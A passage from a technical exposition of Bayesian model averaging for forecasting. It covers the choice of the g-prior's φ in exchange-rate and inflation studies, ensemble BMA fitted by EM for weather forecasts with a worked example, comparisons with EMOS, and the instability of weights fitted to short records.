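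{[1 − 0.05φ/(1 + φ)] / [1 − 0.10φ/(1 + φ)]}⁵⁰.

The table adds a third model with no predictor, whose S² is Y'Y. The last three columns give the weights when all three models have the same prior probability.

| φ | Odds, stronger to weaker | Odds, weaker to no predictor | Weight, stronger | Weight, weaker | Weight, no predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
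| 1 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 14.9 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.9 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

When φ is zero, every coefficient is zero, so the models are identical and the weights stay at their prior values. As φ rises to 20, differences in fit matter more and weight moves to the stronger model. Above 20, the odds between the two one-predictor models hardly change, because they cannot exceed (0.95/0.90)⁵⁰, or 14.9.

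As φ grows, the odds of the weaker model against the model with no predictor peak at about 3.4 and then fall. This happens because each predictor divides the marginal likelihood by √(1 + φ), which grows without limit, while the gain from better fit levels off. At φ = 10,000 the model with no predictor is 7.7 times as probable as the weaker model, even though the weaker model's estimated coefficient is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is significant by a conventional test. At φ = 1,000,000 the model with no predictor is also more probable than the stronger model, whose coefficient is 3.3 standard errors from zero.

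Statisticians call this the Bartlett or Lindley paradox. It has the same cause as the gap between the narrow and wide priors in the previous section, since a φ of 10,000 spreads the coefficient's prior over hundreds of standard errors. A forecaster who picks a huge φ to stay neutral about the coefficients therefore ends up strongly favoring models without predictors.

### Exchange rates

Wright tested several values of φ on exchange rates, which are among the hardest series to forecast. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff argued that exchange-rate models forecast less well than a random walk, which predicts no change. Wright forecast the Canadian dollar, the yen, the pound and the mark (later the euro) against the US dollar for 1993 to 2002, three months to a year ahead, using only data up to the date of each forecast.

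The monthly dataset had 11 candidate models, made up of the random walk and ten regressions with one predictor each, such as relative interest rates or the oil price. A quarterly dataset added variables such as GDP and the money supply, for a total of 20 models. Four currencies, four horizons and two datasets give 32 comparisons. In each, Wright divided the mean squared error of the combination by that of the random walk, so a ratio below 1 is an improvement. (The headings of Wright's tables say root mean square, but the notes below them and the discussion say mean square.)

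| Method | Lowest ratio | Average ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA, φ = 20 | 0.836 | 0.967 | 1.095 |
| BMA, φ = 5 | 0.838 | 0.955 | 1.048 |
| BMA, φ = 2 | 0.853 | 0.954 | 1.035 |
| BMA, φ = 1 | 0.877 | 0.963 | 1.023 |
| BMA, φ = 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.977 | 1.013 |
| Equal weights | 0.799 | 0.985 | 1.056 |

Wright favoured a φ of about 1, which lowered the error by up to 12% and never raised it by more than about 2%. Values of 2 and 5 did slightly better on average over the 32 comparisons, but raised the error by more in the worst case.

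A small φ is safe partly because all the coefficients shrink towards zero as φ falls. The combined forecast then approaches the random walk, so it can't do much worse than the random walk. At φ = 1, the combination typically forecast a change of at most 1.5% over a year. A small φ didn't reproduce the results of equal weighting because it shrinks the forecasts as well as evening out the weights.

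The gains came mostly from the Canadian dollar and the mark. At φ = 1, the combination beat the random walk in every comparison for these two currencies and the yen, though only slightly for the yen. It lost in seven of the eight comparisons for the pound. Wright simulated 500 datasets in which exchange rates were random walks to see how often gains this large would arise by chance. The probability was 5% or less in 11 of the 32 comparisons, all for the Canadian dollar or the mark. The comparisons cover the same ten years and share many predictors, so they amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests.

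Equal weights did better than BMA for the Canadian dollar at every horizon and every φ. In the monthly data, they cut the one-year-ahead error by 20%, compared with 12% for BMA at φ = 1. For the other three currencies, equal weights mostly did worse than the random walk. At horizons of two years or more, BMA also did consistently worse than the random walk.

Wright then averaged over every combination of predictors, which gave 512 models in the monthly data and 131,072 in the quarterly data. With φ at 1 and prior predictor-inclusion probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, the ratios ranged from 0.785 to 1.115. Wright judged that this worked a little less well on balance than using one predictor at a time, but the results were mixed. With an inclusion probability of 0.2, the average ratio was 0.947, better than any of the averages in the table, but the error for the pound four quarters ahead was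 11.5% higher than the random walk's. Using the larger set of models was riskier, and over this decade it improved forecasts for the mark but not for the pound.

The journal version, *Bayesian Model Averaging and exchange rate forecasts* (Wright, 2008), makes a more cautious claim than the working paper. It describes the errors as "slightly smaller" than the random walk's for most currencies and horizons, if there is enough shrinkage.

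### Inflation

A companion study, *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging* (Wright, 2003), used 93 regressions, each with a constant, past inflation and one other predictor. The g-prior determined only the model weights. The coefficients were estimated by ordinary least squares, so φ had no effect on them. Setting φ to zero gives exactly equal weights, and raising it moves the weights away from equality. Because all the models have the same number of coefficients, the size penalty cancels and the Bartlett effect can't occur.

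Wright forecast four measures of US inflation from 1971 to 2003, up to eight quarters ahead, and compared the errors with those of an autoregression, which uses only past inflation. These are three of the results for consumer prices, again as ratios of mean squared errors. The core index leaves out food and energy.

| Forecast | φ = 20 | φ = 5 | φ = 2 | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
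| All prices, 4 quarters ahead, 93 models | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| All prices, 4 quarters ahead, 23 models with asset prices only | 0.918 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| Core prices, 1 quarter ahead, 93 models | 1.046 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

In the first row, equal weights cut the autoregression's error by 20% and BMA with φ at 5 cut it by 25.5%. Raising φ to 20 cut it by 29.5% but did worse than equal weights in the other two rows. Wright called the results at 20 "a bit erratic" and concluded that values of 2 and 5 were perhaps best overall. BMA's advantage over equal weights held both before and after the start of 1987 and for all four measures of inflation, with exceptions mainly at short horizons and high φ.

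To test whether BMA's advantage over equal weighting was luck, Wright counted how often its forecasts were closer to actual inflation. At horizons of three quarters or more and with φ at 5 or less, the count was generally significantly higher than expected by chance at the 10% level. But the gains over equal weighting were much smaller than the gains of either method over the autoregression, so most of the benefit came from combining many models rather than from how they were weighted.

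The prior is centred on zero for every coefficient, including the one on past inflation, which economists expect to be positive. Wright admitted that this was odd as a statement of belief but defended it as a practical way to limit overfitting.

### Rules that fix φ in advance

The most common rules give values of φ far above Wright's. The unit information prior sets φ to n, the number of observations. Dean Foster and Edward George's risk inflation criterion leads to φ = k², where k is the number of candidate predictors. Steel reports that, based on theory and simulations, Fernández and colleagues recommended the larger of the two as a benchmark for researchers with little prior information.

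In a well-known dataset on economic growth, with 72 countries and 41 candidate predictors, this benchmark is 1,681. Each additional predictor must then improve the fit enough to offset a penalty factor of 41, compared with 8.5 if φ is n. In Wright's monthly exchange-rate data, with nine predictors and over 200 months, the benchmark would be above 200, but Wright got the best results with values between 1 and 5.

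Such large values also make the weights more concentrated. Feldkircher and Zeugner (2009), in *Benchmark Priors Revisited*, found that the usual fixed choices tend to put most of the posterior probability on a tiny set of models, which they called the "supermodel effect". The size penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose one model contains all the useful predictors, dropping any of them would ruin the fit, and 30 other candidates add nothing to it. With equal prior probabilities, the model without any of the 30 gets a weight of

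[1 + 1/√(1 + φ)]⁻³⁰.

This is 74% with φ at 10,000, 6% with φ at 100 and about 1 in 190,000 with φ at 3.

If the 30 predictors are useless, a high weight on the model without them is correct. In most forecasting problems, though, many predictors have weak effects, and a large φ penalises a weak predictor as heavily as a useless one. The forecast then relies on a few models because φ is large, no matter how noisy the data are. A very small φ spreads weight over thousands of models with unnecessary predictors, but it also shrinks their coefficients, which limits how much they harm the forecast.

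The argument for letting φ grow with n is that it helps find the true model. Ley and Steel (2012), in *Mixtures of g-priors for Bayesian Model Averaging with Economic Applications*, simulated data in which none of 15 candidate predictors had any effect. With φ = n, the median probability of the correct model rose from 71% with 50 observations to 98% with 10,000. With φ = k², or 225, it stayed at about 87%, because neither the penalty for adding a predictor nor the chance improvement in fit from a useless one changes much as the sample grows. This matters less for forecasting, because in a large sample the estimated coefficient of a useless predictor is close to zero anyway.

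### Estimating φ from the data

*Empirical Bayes* methods choose the φ with the highest marginal likelihood. For a single model, setting the derivative of the log marginal likelihood to zero gives

φ = (TR² − p) / [p(1 − R²)],

or zero if the result is negative. In the example with 100 observations, this is 10 for the stronger predictor and 4.2 for the weaker one.

The formula helps to explain why Wright's best values were so far from the usual rules. With 200 observations and one predictor that explains half the variation, it gives a φ of 198, almost exactly the unit information prior's value of 200. If the predictor explains only 2%, which is more realistic for exchange rates, the formula gives about 3. Setting φ to n therefore assumes strong predictors, which is usually wrong for series that are hard to forecast.

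The *local* version of empirical Bayes estimates a separate φ for each model. With φ at zero, any model has the same marginal likelihood as the model with no predictors, so with its best φ it can't have a lower one. The model with no predictors therefore never has a higher marginal likelihood than any other, even when it is true. Steel reports simulations by Li and Clyde, for a broader class of regressions, in which no predictor mattered but the local version almost always selected the model with all of them. The *global* version avoids this problem by choosing the single φ that maximises the average marginal likelihood across all models. In the three-model example, that φ is about 9.5.

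Fernández and colleagues object to any prior that depends on the values of the variable to be forecast. Such a prior uses the data twice, so the resulting weights are not strictly probabilities conditional on the data. The harm may be small in practice. Steel notes that Liang and colleagues found little difference between empirical Bayes and a fully Bayesian treatment, although the evidence from other comparisons is mixed.

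### Giving φ a prior of its own

The full Bayesian treatment regards φ as one more unknown and averages over it. Liang and colleagues proposed the *hyper-g prior*,

p(φ) = [(a − 2)/2] (1 + φ)^(−a/2),

with a between 2 and 4. At a = 4, every value of the multiplier φ/(1 + φ) between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Each model's marginal likelihood is then an average over all values of φ, with more weight on the values that suit the data. In the earlier example, this prior gives the stronger model odds of 5.8 to 1 over the weaker one, about the same as a fixed φ of 2, and the weaker model odds of 2.3 to 1 over no predictor.

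A prior on φ can also avoid what Liang and colleagues call the information paradox, in which a fixed φ limits the odds in favour of a model however well it fits. Suppose a model with five predictors and an intercept fits ten observations perfectly. Under Steel's formula, its odds over the intercept-only model are (1 + φ)², which is just 4 if φ is 1. A suitable prior on φ removes this limit, because a near-perfect fit shifts the average towards very large values of φ.

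Feldkircher and Zeugner proposed a hyper-g prior to remedy the supermodel effect. Its shrinkage depends on the quality of the data, so noisy data lead to a smaller φ and more even model weights. In their application to economic growth, the evidence for several predictors differed considerably from earlier results.

The hyper-g prior is worse at identifying the true model. In Ley and Steel's simulations with 15 useless predictors, it gave the correct model a probability of only 8% or 9%, whether there were 50 observations or 10,000. A modified version, hyper-g/n, applies the same prior to φ/n, which makes large values of φ more plausible as the sample grows. With this version, the probability rose from 44% with 50 observations to 98% with 10,000.

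Ley and Steel compared 14 priors on φ, along with the fixed values n and k², on two datasets on economic growth and one on wages. For each dataset, they randomly split the observations into estimation and prediction sets 50 times and computed the log score on the prediction set. The scores were similar for most priors. In the first growth dataset, k² and a prior tightly concentrated around the benchmark did somewhat worse. In the wage data, with 1,190 workers and 26 predictors, the choice made practically no difference, and a single regression with all the predictors forecast about as well as BMA.

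The marginal likelihoods separated the priors more clearly. In the first growth dataset they were highest for φ between about 15 and 50, somewhat below the 72 observations and far below the benchmark of 1,681. The other two datasets gave similar ranges, but the wage data had over a thousand observations. The unit information prior, which sets φ to the number of observations, therefore gave a reasonable value for growth and one far too large for wages. Ley and Steel recommended hyper-g/n with a = 3 and a prior on the multiplier with the same mean as under the benchmark, but with a wide enough spread for the data to outweigh it. Neither had failed badly in any of their tests.

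These tests used predictions for randomly chosen countries and workers, so they provide less evidence about forecasting the future. Feldkircher (2010), in *Forecast combination and Bayesian model averaging*, tested forecasts based on the predictive likelihood and found that a rule by Laud and Ibrahim gave the best results. In the version that Fernández and colleagues describe, this rule keeps φ between about 6 and 9 for models with up to 15 predictors, much closer to Wright's values than to the benchmark. The averaged forecasts were best at predicting the direction of change, but a single model containing every predictor with a posterior inclusion probability of at least one half had smaller errors.

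### Choosing φ by past forecasts

Wright suggested a more direct method: at each date, choose the φ that would have given the best forecasts up to then. Wright acknowledged that a purist Bayesian would reject this, like empirical Bayes, because it lets the prior depend on the data, but argued that it is justified if BMA is just a practical forecasting tool. A forecaster who sees the prior as protection against overfitting, rather than as a belief, has little reason to object to tuning it.

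The two approaches are closer than the objection suggests. A log marginal likelihood is a sum of one-step log scores, so global empirical Bayes chooses φ by a kind of forecasting record. The match isn't exact, because the g-prior uses predictor values from the whole sample, including those a forecaster would not yet have seen. Wright's method can use a different measure of forecast accuracy, such as squared error a year ahead. The g-prior also gives exact formulas, which avoid the simulation noise that made Gustafsson and Villani's choice of shrinkage vary from run to run.

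Past forecasts are still a noisy guide to φ when the record is short. Ten years of one-year-ahead forecasts contain only about ten that do not overlap, and the differences in accuracy between neighbouring values of φ are small. Wright did not test choosing φ from past forecasts in either study, but reported results for five fixed values. A forecaster at the time therefore could not have known the favoured values, about 1 for exchange rates and 2 to 5 for inflation, because they were identified from the outcomes. For exchange rates, this hindsight matters little to the comparison with the random walk, because BMA beat it on average at all five values. It matters more for the choice between BMA and equal weights, since for inflation a φ of 20 gave some of the largest gains over equal weights and some of the clearest losses.

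## Fitting weights to forecasts made by others

A forecaster needs the model itself to compute its marginal likelihood, but often has only the model's forecasts. Weather forecasting is the main example. A weather model simulates the atmosphere and produces one temperature for each place and hour, without a probability. Weather services run such models several times, from different estimates of the current weather or with different physics, and call the resulting set of forecasts an *ensemble*. The members of an ensemble usually differ less from each other than from the actual weather, because the runs vary only some of the things that could be wrong.

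In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005), Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues proposed *ensemble BMA*, a variant that needs only past forecasts and outcomes. It turns each member's single-number forecast into a density and then fits weights to the densities.

### From single numbers to a density

A member's forecasts may be consistently too warm or too cold, so the forecaster begins by regressing past outcomes on that member's past forecasts. If fₖ is the forecast of member k, the regression gives an intercept aₖ and a slope bₖ, and the corrected forecast is mₖ = aₖ + bₖfₖ. A normal density centred on mₖ then describes the outcomes to expect if member k is the best of the ensemble on that occasion. With K members, the combined predictive density is

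p(y | f₁, …, f_K) = Σ wₖ N(y; mₖ, σ²),

where N(y; m, σ²) is the normal density at y with mean m and variance σ². The weights wₖ add up to one, and all members share the same σ. The variance splits into between-member and within-member parts, as for any linear pool. A raw ensemble shows only the first part, which is why it is too narrow even when its spread is a useful guide to the size of the error.

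The forecaster chooses the weights and σ that make the past outcomes most probable. Over n past occasions, they maximise

log L = Σₜ log [Σₖ wₖ N(yₜ; mₖₜ, σ²)].

An occasion is one weather station on one day, so a region with hundreds of stations provides thousands of occasions in a few weeks. No formula gives the maximum of the log-likelihood, because the unknowns are inside the logarithm of a sum. The *expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm* searches for the maximum iteratively, treating which member was best on each occasion as missing data. If the forecaster knew which member was best each time, each member's weight would be the share of occasions on which it was best.

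The E step estimates the missing data from the current weights and σ. The probability that member k was the best on occasion t is

rₖₜ = wₖ N(yₜ; mₖₜ, σ²) / Σⱼ wⱼ N(yₜ; mⱼₜ, σ²).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a single occasion, with the current weights as the prior. The M step then updates the weights and σ:

wₖ = (1/n) Σₜ rₖₜ and σ² = (1/n) Σₜ Σₖ rₖₜ (yₜ − mₖₜ)².

The algorithm repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. No iteration can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, so the starting values matter. Raftery and colleagues then keep the weights and adjust σ to give the lowest CRPS on the training data.

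### One iteration by hand

Suppose the temperatures on three days were 15, 11 and 10 degrees. Forecaster A predicted 14, 10 and 12, and the regression leaves these forecasts unchanged, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Forecaster B predicted 11, 11 and 8, which is 2 degrees too low on average, and the regression raises each forecast by 2. The algorithm starts with equal weights and a σ of 1 degree.

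| Day | Outcome | A, corrected | B, corrected | Density under A | Density under B | Probability A was best | Probability B was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The last two columns are the E step. On day 1, the equal weights cancel and A's probability is 0.242/(0.242 + 0.054), or 0.818. In the M step, A's new weight is the average of its three probabilities, (0.818 + 0.818 + 0.119)/3 = 0.585, which leaves 0.415 for B. The squared errors are 1, 1 and 4 for A and 4, 4 and 0 for B, so the new variance is

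σ² = (0.818 × 1 + 0.182 × 4 + 0.818 × 1 + 0.182 × 4 + 0.119 × 4 + 0.881 × 0)/3 = 1.19.

The new σ is 1.09 degrees, and the log-likelihood has risen from −5.31 to −5.21. The second iteration raises A's weight to 0.62 and the third to 0.65. The algorithm converges to weights of about 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, with a σ of about 1.2 degrees.

### Mixture weights and posterior model probabilities

Raftery and colleagues estimate the weights wₖ by maximum likelihood, as do Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues (2007) in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*. Neither EM step contains a marginal likelihood or a prior probability for a model, so the estimates are mixture weights. Even so, Raftery and colleagues call wₖ the posterior probability that member k is the best, and Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues write the weight as P(Mₖ | y) and give Bayes'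 theorem for it. *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery, 2010) acknowledges that the method differs from BMA in the traditional sense.

The two kinds of weight come from different accounts of how the data arose. Write gₖ(yₜ) for the density that member k gave to outcome t. In standard BMA, one model generates the whole record, so the probability of the record is

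Σₖ P(Mₖ) Πₜ gₖ(yₜ),

where Π multiplies the terms for all occasions. In ensemble BMA, a new draw picks the best member on every occasion, and the probability is

Πₜ [Σₖ wₖ gₖ(yₜ)].

In the first expression, small advantages compound until one model dominates. The second has a separate sum for each occasion, so a member that is best on three days in ten can keep a weight of about 0.3 indefinitely.

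The three-day example shows how much the results can differ. If the same pattern of forecasts and outcomes repeats ten times, the EM weights stay at 0.70 and 0.30, because both M-step formulas are averages. Posterior model probabilities change because they depend on the total squared error, which grows by 6 for A and 8 for B in each three-day cycle. With equal priors and σ fixed at 1.2 degrees, the odds in favour of A are 2 to 1 after three days and about 1,000 to 1 after thirty. A mixture can also put all its weight on one member, but only if adding any of the others would make the combined forecast worse.

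Maximising log L chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best total log score over the training period, so the method is closely related to stacking. It doesn't require any member to be true, but the classical optimality result for BMA does not cover these weights, so the case for them depends on how well they forecast.

Fitting by EM also ignores uncertainty about the weights and variances. *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members* (Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting, 2010) describes a comparison in which Vrugt and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo to account for this uncertainty. The forecasts were similar but took much more computation. That similarity is plausible when thousands of observations determine a handful of weights, but weights fitted to a few dozen observations from a single station can be erratic.

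### The 2005 test

Raftery and colleagues tested the method on 48-hour temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. The forecasts came from the University of Washington's five-member ensemble, whose members were runs of the same regional weather model with starting conditions from different sources. Each day, the researchers re-estimated all the parameters from the most recent 25 days of available data.

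The five forecasts divide the possible outcomes into six ranges. If the ensemble had been calibrated, the outcome would have been equally likely to fall in each one. Four of these ranges lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so 66.7% of outcomes should have fallen there, but 29% did. BMA's 66.7% intervals contained 66.9% of outcomes, and its 90% intervals contained 90.0%.

The BMA intervals were wider than the ensemble's range but 66% shorter than 90% intervals from climatology, averaging 9.6 degrees compared with 28.3. Climatology here means the distribution of all the observations in the dataset, the same for every station and day, so it is easy to beat for temperature, which varies with altitude and season. Sea-level pressure varies much less with either, but the BMA intervals for pressure were still far shorter, at 8.3 millibars compared with 21.8.

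The root mean squared error of the BMA mean was 2.94 degrees, 7% below the 3.15 of the best member. Most of the gain came from bias correction, which alone reduced the best member's error to 3.01. A companion study on the same test days, *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005), reports an error of 2.95 for the plain average of the five corrected forecasts, with a 40-day window. The fitted weights therefore added almost nothing to the point forecast, and ensemble BMA's contribution was a realistic spread.

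#### The forecast for Packwood

For example, on 12 June 2000 the members disagreed sharply about the temperature two days later at Packwood, Washington. The training errors below are root mean squared errors after bias correction, and temperatures are in degrees Celsius.

| Member | Source of starting conditions | Corrected forecast | Training error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | US weather service | 12.1 | 3.11 | 0.38 |
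| ETA | US weather service | 18.1 | 3.17 | 0.27 |
| NGM | US weather service | 19.3 | 3.22 | 0.03 |
| GEM | Canadian weather service | 17.7 | 3.36 | 0.24 |
| NOGAPS | US Navy | 12.4 | 3.49 | 0.08 |

The combined density has two peaks, one near 12 degrees with 46% of the weight and one near 18 with 54%. Its mean is about 15.3 degrees, which none of the members had forecast. The observed temperature was 19.5 degrees, above all five forecasts but inside BMA's 90% interval.

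NGM had the third-smallest training error but the smallest weight. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with ETA's, which were slightly better, so it added little information. GEM was less accurate but also less like the others, and got eight times NGM's weight. Standard BMA with equal priors does not reduce a model's weight for being nearly a copy of another. NGM's weight was low throughout the test, and removing it left the CRPS unchanged at 1.62. The university dropped it from the ensemble in August 2000.

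#### The choice of window

A short window adapts faster than a long one when the relative quality of the members changes, but its estimates are less precise. A forgetting factor involves the same trade-off, but reduces the weight on older data gradually. Raftery and colleagues compared windows of 10 to 60 days in five-day steps. Errors fell as the window lengthened to 25 days and then levelled off, while the intervals kept widening. Coverage of the 90% intervals was 90.0% at 25 days and higher with longer windows.

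They made this choice using the same days they used for the results, which partly explains the exact match between 90% and 90.0%. The test also covered only 39 days, all in one spring. Later studies support the general range, if not the exact number. The best windows were 25 days for wind and 30 for rain in the same region, and about 40 for temperature at Canadian stations.

Raftery and colleagues simulated ensembles with other faults. When the forecasts had no relation to the outcomes, the regression slopes fell to nearly zero and BMA reverted to climatology, with 90.1% coverage. When the ensemble was already calibrated, BMA did slightly worse. It made the forecasts a little too wide, and the 66.7% intervals contained 71.7% of outcomes.

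### Rain and wind

Normal densities suit temperature and pressure but not rainfall, which is often exactly zero and otherwise heavily skewed. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues, 2007) therefore gives each member a density in two parts. A logistic regression on the cube root of the member's forecast gives the probability of rain. If there is rain, the cube root of the amount follows a *gamma distribution*, a skewed distribution on positive numbers. EM estimates the weights as before, but the M step has to find the variance parameters numerically.

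On 19 May 2003, all nine members of the enlarged Washington ensemble forecast no rain at Port Angeles. BMA gave a 17% chance of rain because the members' dry forecasts had been wrong before. That day, 0.02 inches fell. Over 2003 and 2004, the average CRPS was 0.056 inches for BMA, 0.076 for the raw ensemble and 0.078 for climatology.

A separate logistic regression for each threshold was slightly better than BMA at forecasting whether rainfall would exceed amounts between 0.05 and 1.5 inches. BMA was better at 2 inches and above. Rain that heavy is rare, so a regression for one such threshold has few cases to learn from, while BMA uses the whole record. But the raw ensemble did about as well as BMA at 3 inches and above.

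For wind speed, Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery used gamma densities without the cube root. The mean μ and the standard deviation s are each linear functions of the forecast, and the gamma distribution has shape μ²/s² and scale s²/μ. With the average estimates for 2003, the model corrects forecasts of strong wind downward and gives them wider densities. A forecast of 10 knots gives a mean of 10.1 and a standard deviation of 3.9, and a forecast of 20 knots gives 17.3 and 6.4.

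The range of the raw eight-member ensemble should have contained 77.8% of wind speeds but contained only 33.3%. BMA's 77.8% intervals contained 77.5%. Using one regression for all eight members, instead of a separate one for each, made practically no difference to the CRPS. Sloughter and colleagues recommend this simpler version, though it would be a poor choice for an ensemble whose members had different biases.

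### Interchangeable and missing members

Many ensembles consist of runs that differ only in small random changes to the starting conditions. No run is better than another in the long term, so separate weights would only fit noise. Fraley and colleagues give all members of such a group the same weight and regression coefficients. The E step is unchanged, and the M step averages the resulting probabilities over the group as well as over the occasions.

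They applied this to a combined 88-member ensemble of eight distinct runs and 80 interchangeable ones, so the program had to estimate only nine different weights. The table gives the average CRPS, in degrees, for 24-hour temperature forecasts in 2007.

| Ensemble | Raw | After BMA |
|---|---|---|
| Eight distinct members | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| 80 interchangeable members | 2.84 | 1.76 |
| All 88 | 2.64 | 1.48 |

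Adding the 80 weaker forecasts to the raw ensemble made it much worse, but after BMA the combination was better than either part alone. When Fraley and colleagues treated the 80 members as distinct, the individual weights varied widely from day to day, but their total hardly changed and the CRPS was still 1.48. Treating the members as interchangeable reduces computing time and makes the weights easier to interpret, but it does not improve the forecasts.

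Members also go missing when a computer or a data link fails. In the 2006 temperature data, 16% of occasions lacked at least one of the eight distinct members. For training, the E step can divide by the weighted average density of the available members, which keeps incomplete occasions in the sample. For forecasting, Fraley and colleagues recommend dropping the missing members and rescaling the other weights so they sum to one. They first add 0.0001 to each weight, in case the available members all have weights close to zero. More elaborate methods, such as estimating the missing forecasts from the others, gave almost identical scores.

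### A simpler regression

Gneiting and colleagues' companion study proposed a rival method, *ensemble model output statistics* (EMOS), which uses one normal density instead of a mixture:

N(a + b₁f₁ + … + b_K f_K, c + dS²).

The mean comes from a single regression on all the members together, and S² is the variance of the ensemble. If disagreement among the members is a good guide to the size of the error, d is large. If not, d is close to zero and the spread is nearly constant. The coefficients are those with the lowest average CRPS on the training data, which is easy to compute because the CRPS of a normal forecast has an exact formula. With mean μ, standard deviation s and standardised error u = (y − μ)/s, it is

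CRPS = s {u[2Φ(u) − 1] + 2ϕ(u) − 1/√π},

where ϕ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Unlike mixture weights, the regression coefficients can be negative. For pressure forecasts on 25 May 2000, ETA had a coefficient of −0.16, so a higher pressure forecast from ETA lowered the combined forecast. Such values arise when members are nearly copies of each other. A version that rules out negative coefficients produced equally good forecasts and left out ETA and NGM.

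Both 2005 studies used the same ensemble and test days, though EMOS had a 40-day window and BMA a 25-day one.

| Measure | BMA | EMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature: root mean squared error (degrees) | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Temperature: CRPS (degrees) | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Temperature: coverage of 66.7% intervals | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Temperature: average width of those intervals (degrees) | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Pressure: root mean squared error (millibars) | 2.59 | 2.48 |
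| Pressure: coverage of 66.7% intervals | 65.4% | 65.9% |
| Pressure: average width of those intervals (millibars) | 4.9 | 4.7 |

BMA and EMOS are about equally accurate for temperature, and EMOS is about 4% more accurate for pressure. One possible reason is that BMA corrects each member separately. In Raftery and colleagues' simulation of a calibrated ensemble, the true mean has a variance of 66.8 across occasions and each member adds independent noise with a variance of 6. The best slope for one member is 66.8/(66.8 + 6), or 0.92. Averaging five members cuts the noise variance to 1.2, so the best slope for their average is 66.8/(66.8 + 1.2), or 0.98. BMA averages five forecasts already multiplied by about 0.92, which pulls the result too far towards the long-run mean. EMOS avoids this by estimating the coefficients jointly.

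In an early critique, *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, Jewson also argued that BMA as applied to temperature would leave both the mean and the uncertainty imperfectly calibrated. BMA's advantage is that its density can take shapes that EMOS cannot produce, such as the two peaks at Packwood. But most of the BMA densities in the 2005 study had only one peak, so this flexibility seldom matters for a small ensemble.

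### Electricity faults

Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, forecast the daily number of faults in districts of two British networks, up to four days ahead. They start from 51 weather forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one at high resolution and 50 from an ensemble. They use a statistical model to convert each weather forecast into a probability distribution for the number of faults, and finally combine the 51 distributions.

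Maia and colleagues call this step BMA and cite the 2005 paper, but they set the weights by a rule instead of estimating them. At the start of the forecast period, the high-resolution forecast gets 50 times the weight of each other member, or half the total. Its advantage then shrinks steadily, and after 72 hours all 51 forecasts have equal weight. They use this rule because the ensemble tends to be too spread out in the first day or two.

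They also average quantiles instead of densities, so the result is not a linear pool. Averaging the densities of two equally wide bell curves centred on 2 and 8 gives two peaks. Averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 5 with the same width as the originals, which removes the between-forecast variance.

In forecasts for past dates, the combination scored better than either the ensemble or the high-resolution forecast alone, especially in the first 48 hours. Engineers at one network operator tried the system from October 2024 and found its forecasts accurate enough to use in planning for storms. The study supports combining the two sources, but it provides little evidence about EM weights because it did not fit any. Maia and colleagues list optimising or replacing the combination step as future work.

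## Keeping weight on several models when the record is short

A weather service can fit five weights to thousands of observations. Election forecasters get one presidential result every four years, and a central bank that surveys 20 economists each quarter collects only 20 outcomes in five years. Weights fitted to so few outcomes tend to concentrate on a handful of models, and luck strongly influences which ones.

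### How luck decides the weights

The EM algorithm for ensemble BMA shows why weights often fall all the way to zero. Its M step sets each weight to the average probability that the model was best. Write p(yₜ) for the density that the combined forecast gave to outcome t. When the algorithm stops changing,

wₖ = wₖ × (1/n) Σₜ gₖ(yₜ)/p(yₜ),

so either the weight is zero or the ratio gₖ/p averages exactly 1. At the maximum, a model whose ratio averages less than 1 gets nothing, however small the shortfall.

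Suppose model A assigned the last three inflation figures densities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25, and model B assigned them 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. B's densities divided by A's are 0.8, 1.1 and 0.8. These average 0.9, which is below 1, so A gets all the weight. Now suppose the third figure had been the same distance from A's forecast but on the other side, so that A's density was still 0.25 but B's was 0.30. A's densities divided by B's are then 1.25, 0.91 and 0.83. These average 0.997, also below 1, so changing this one outcome moves all the weight from A to B.

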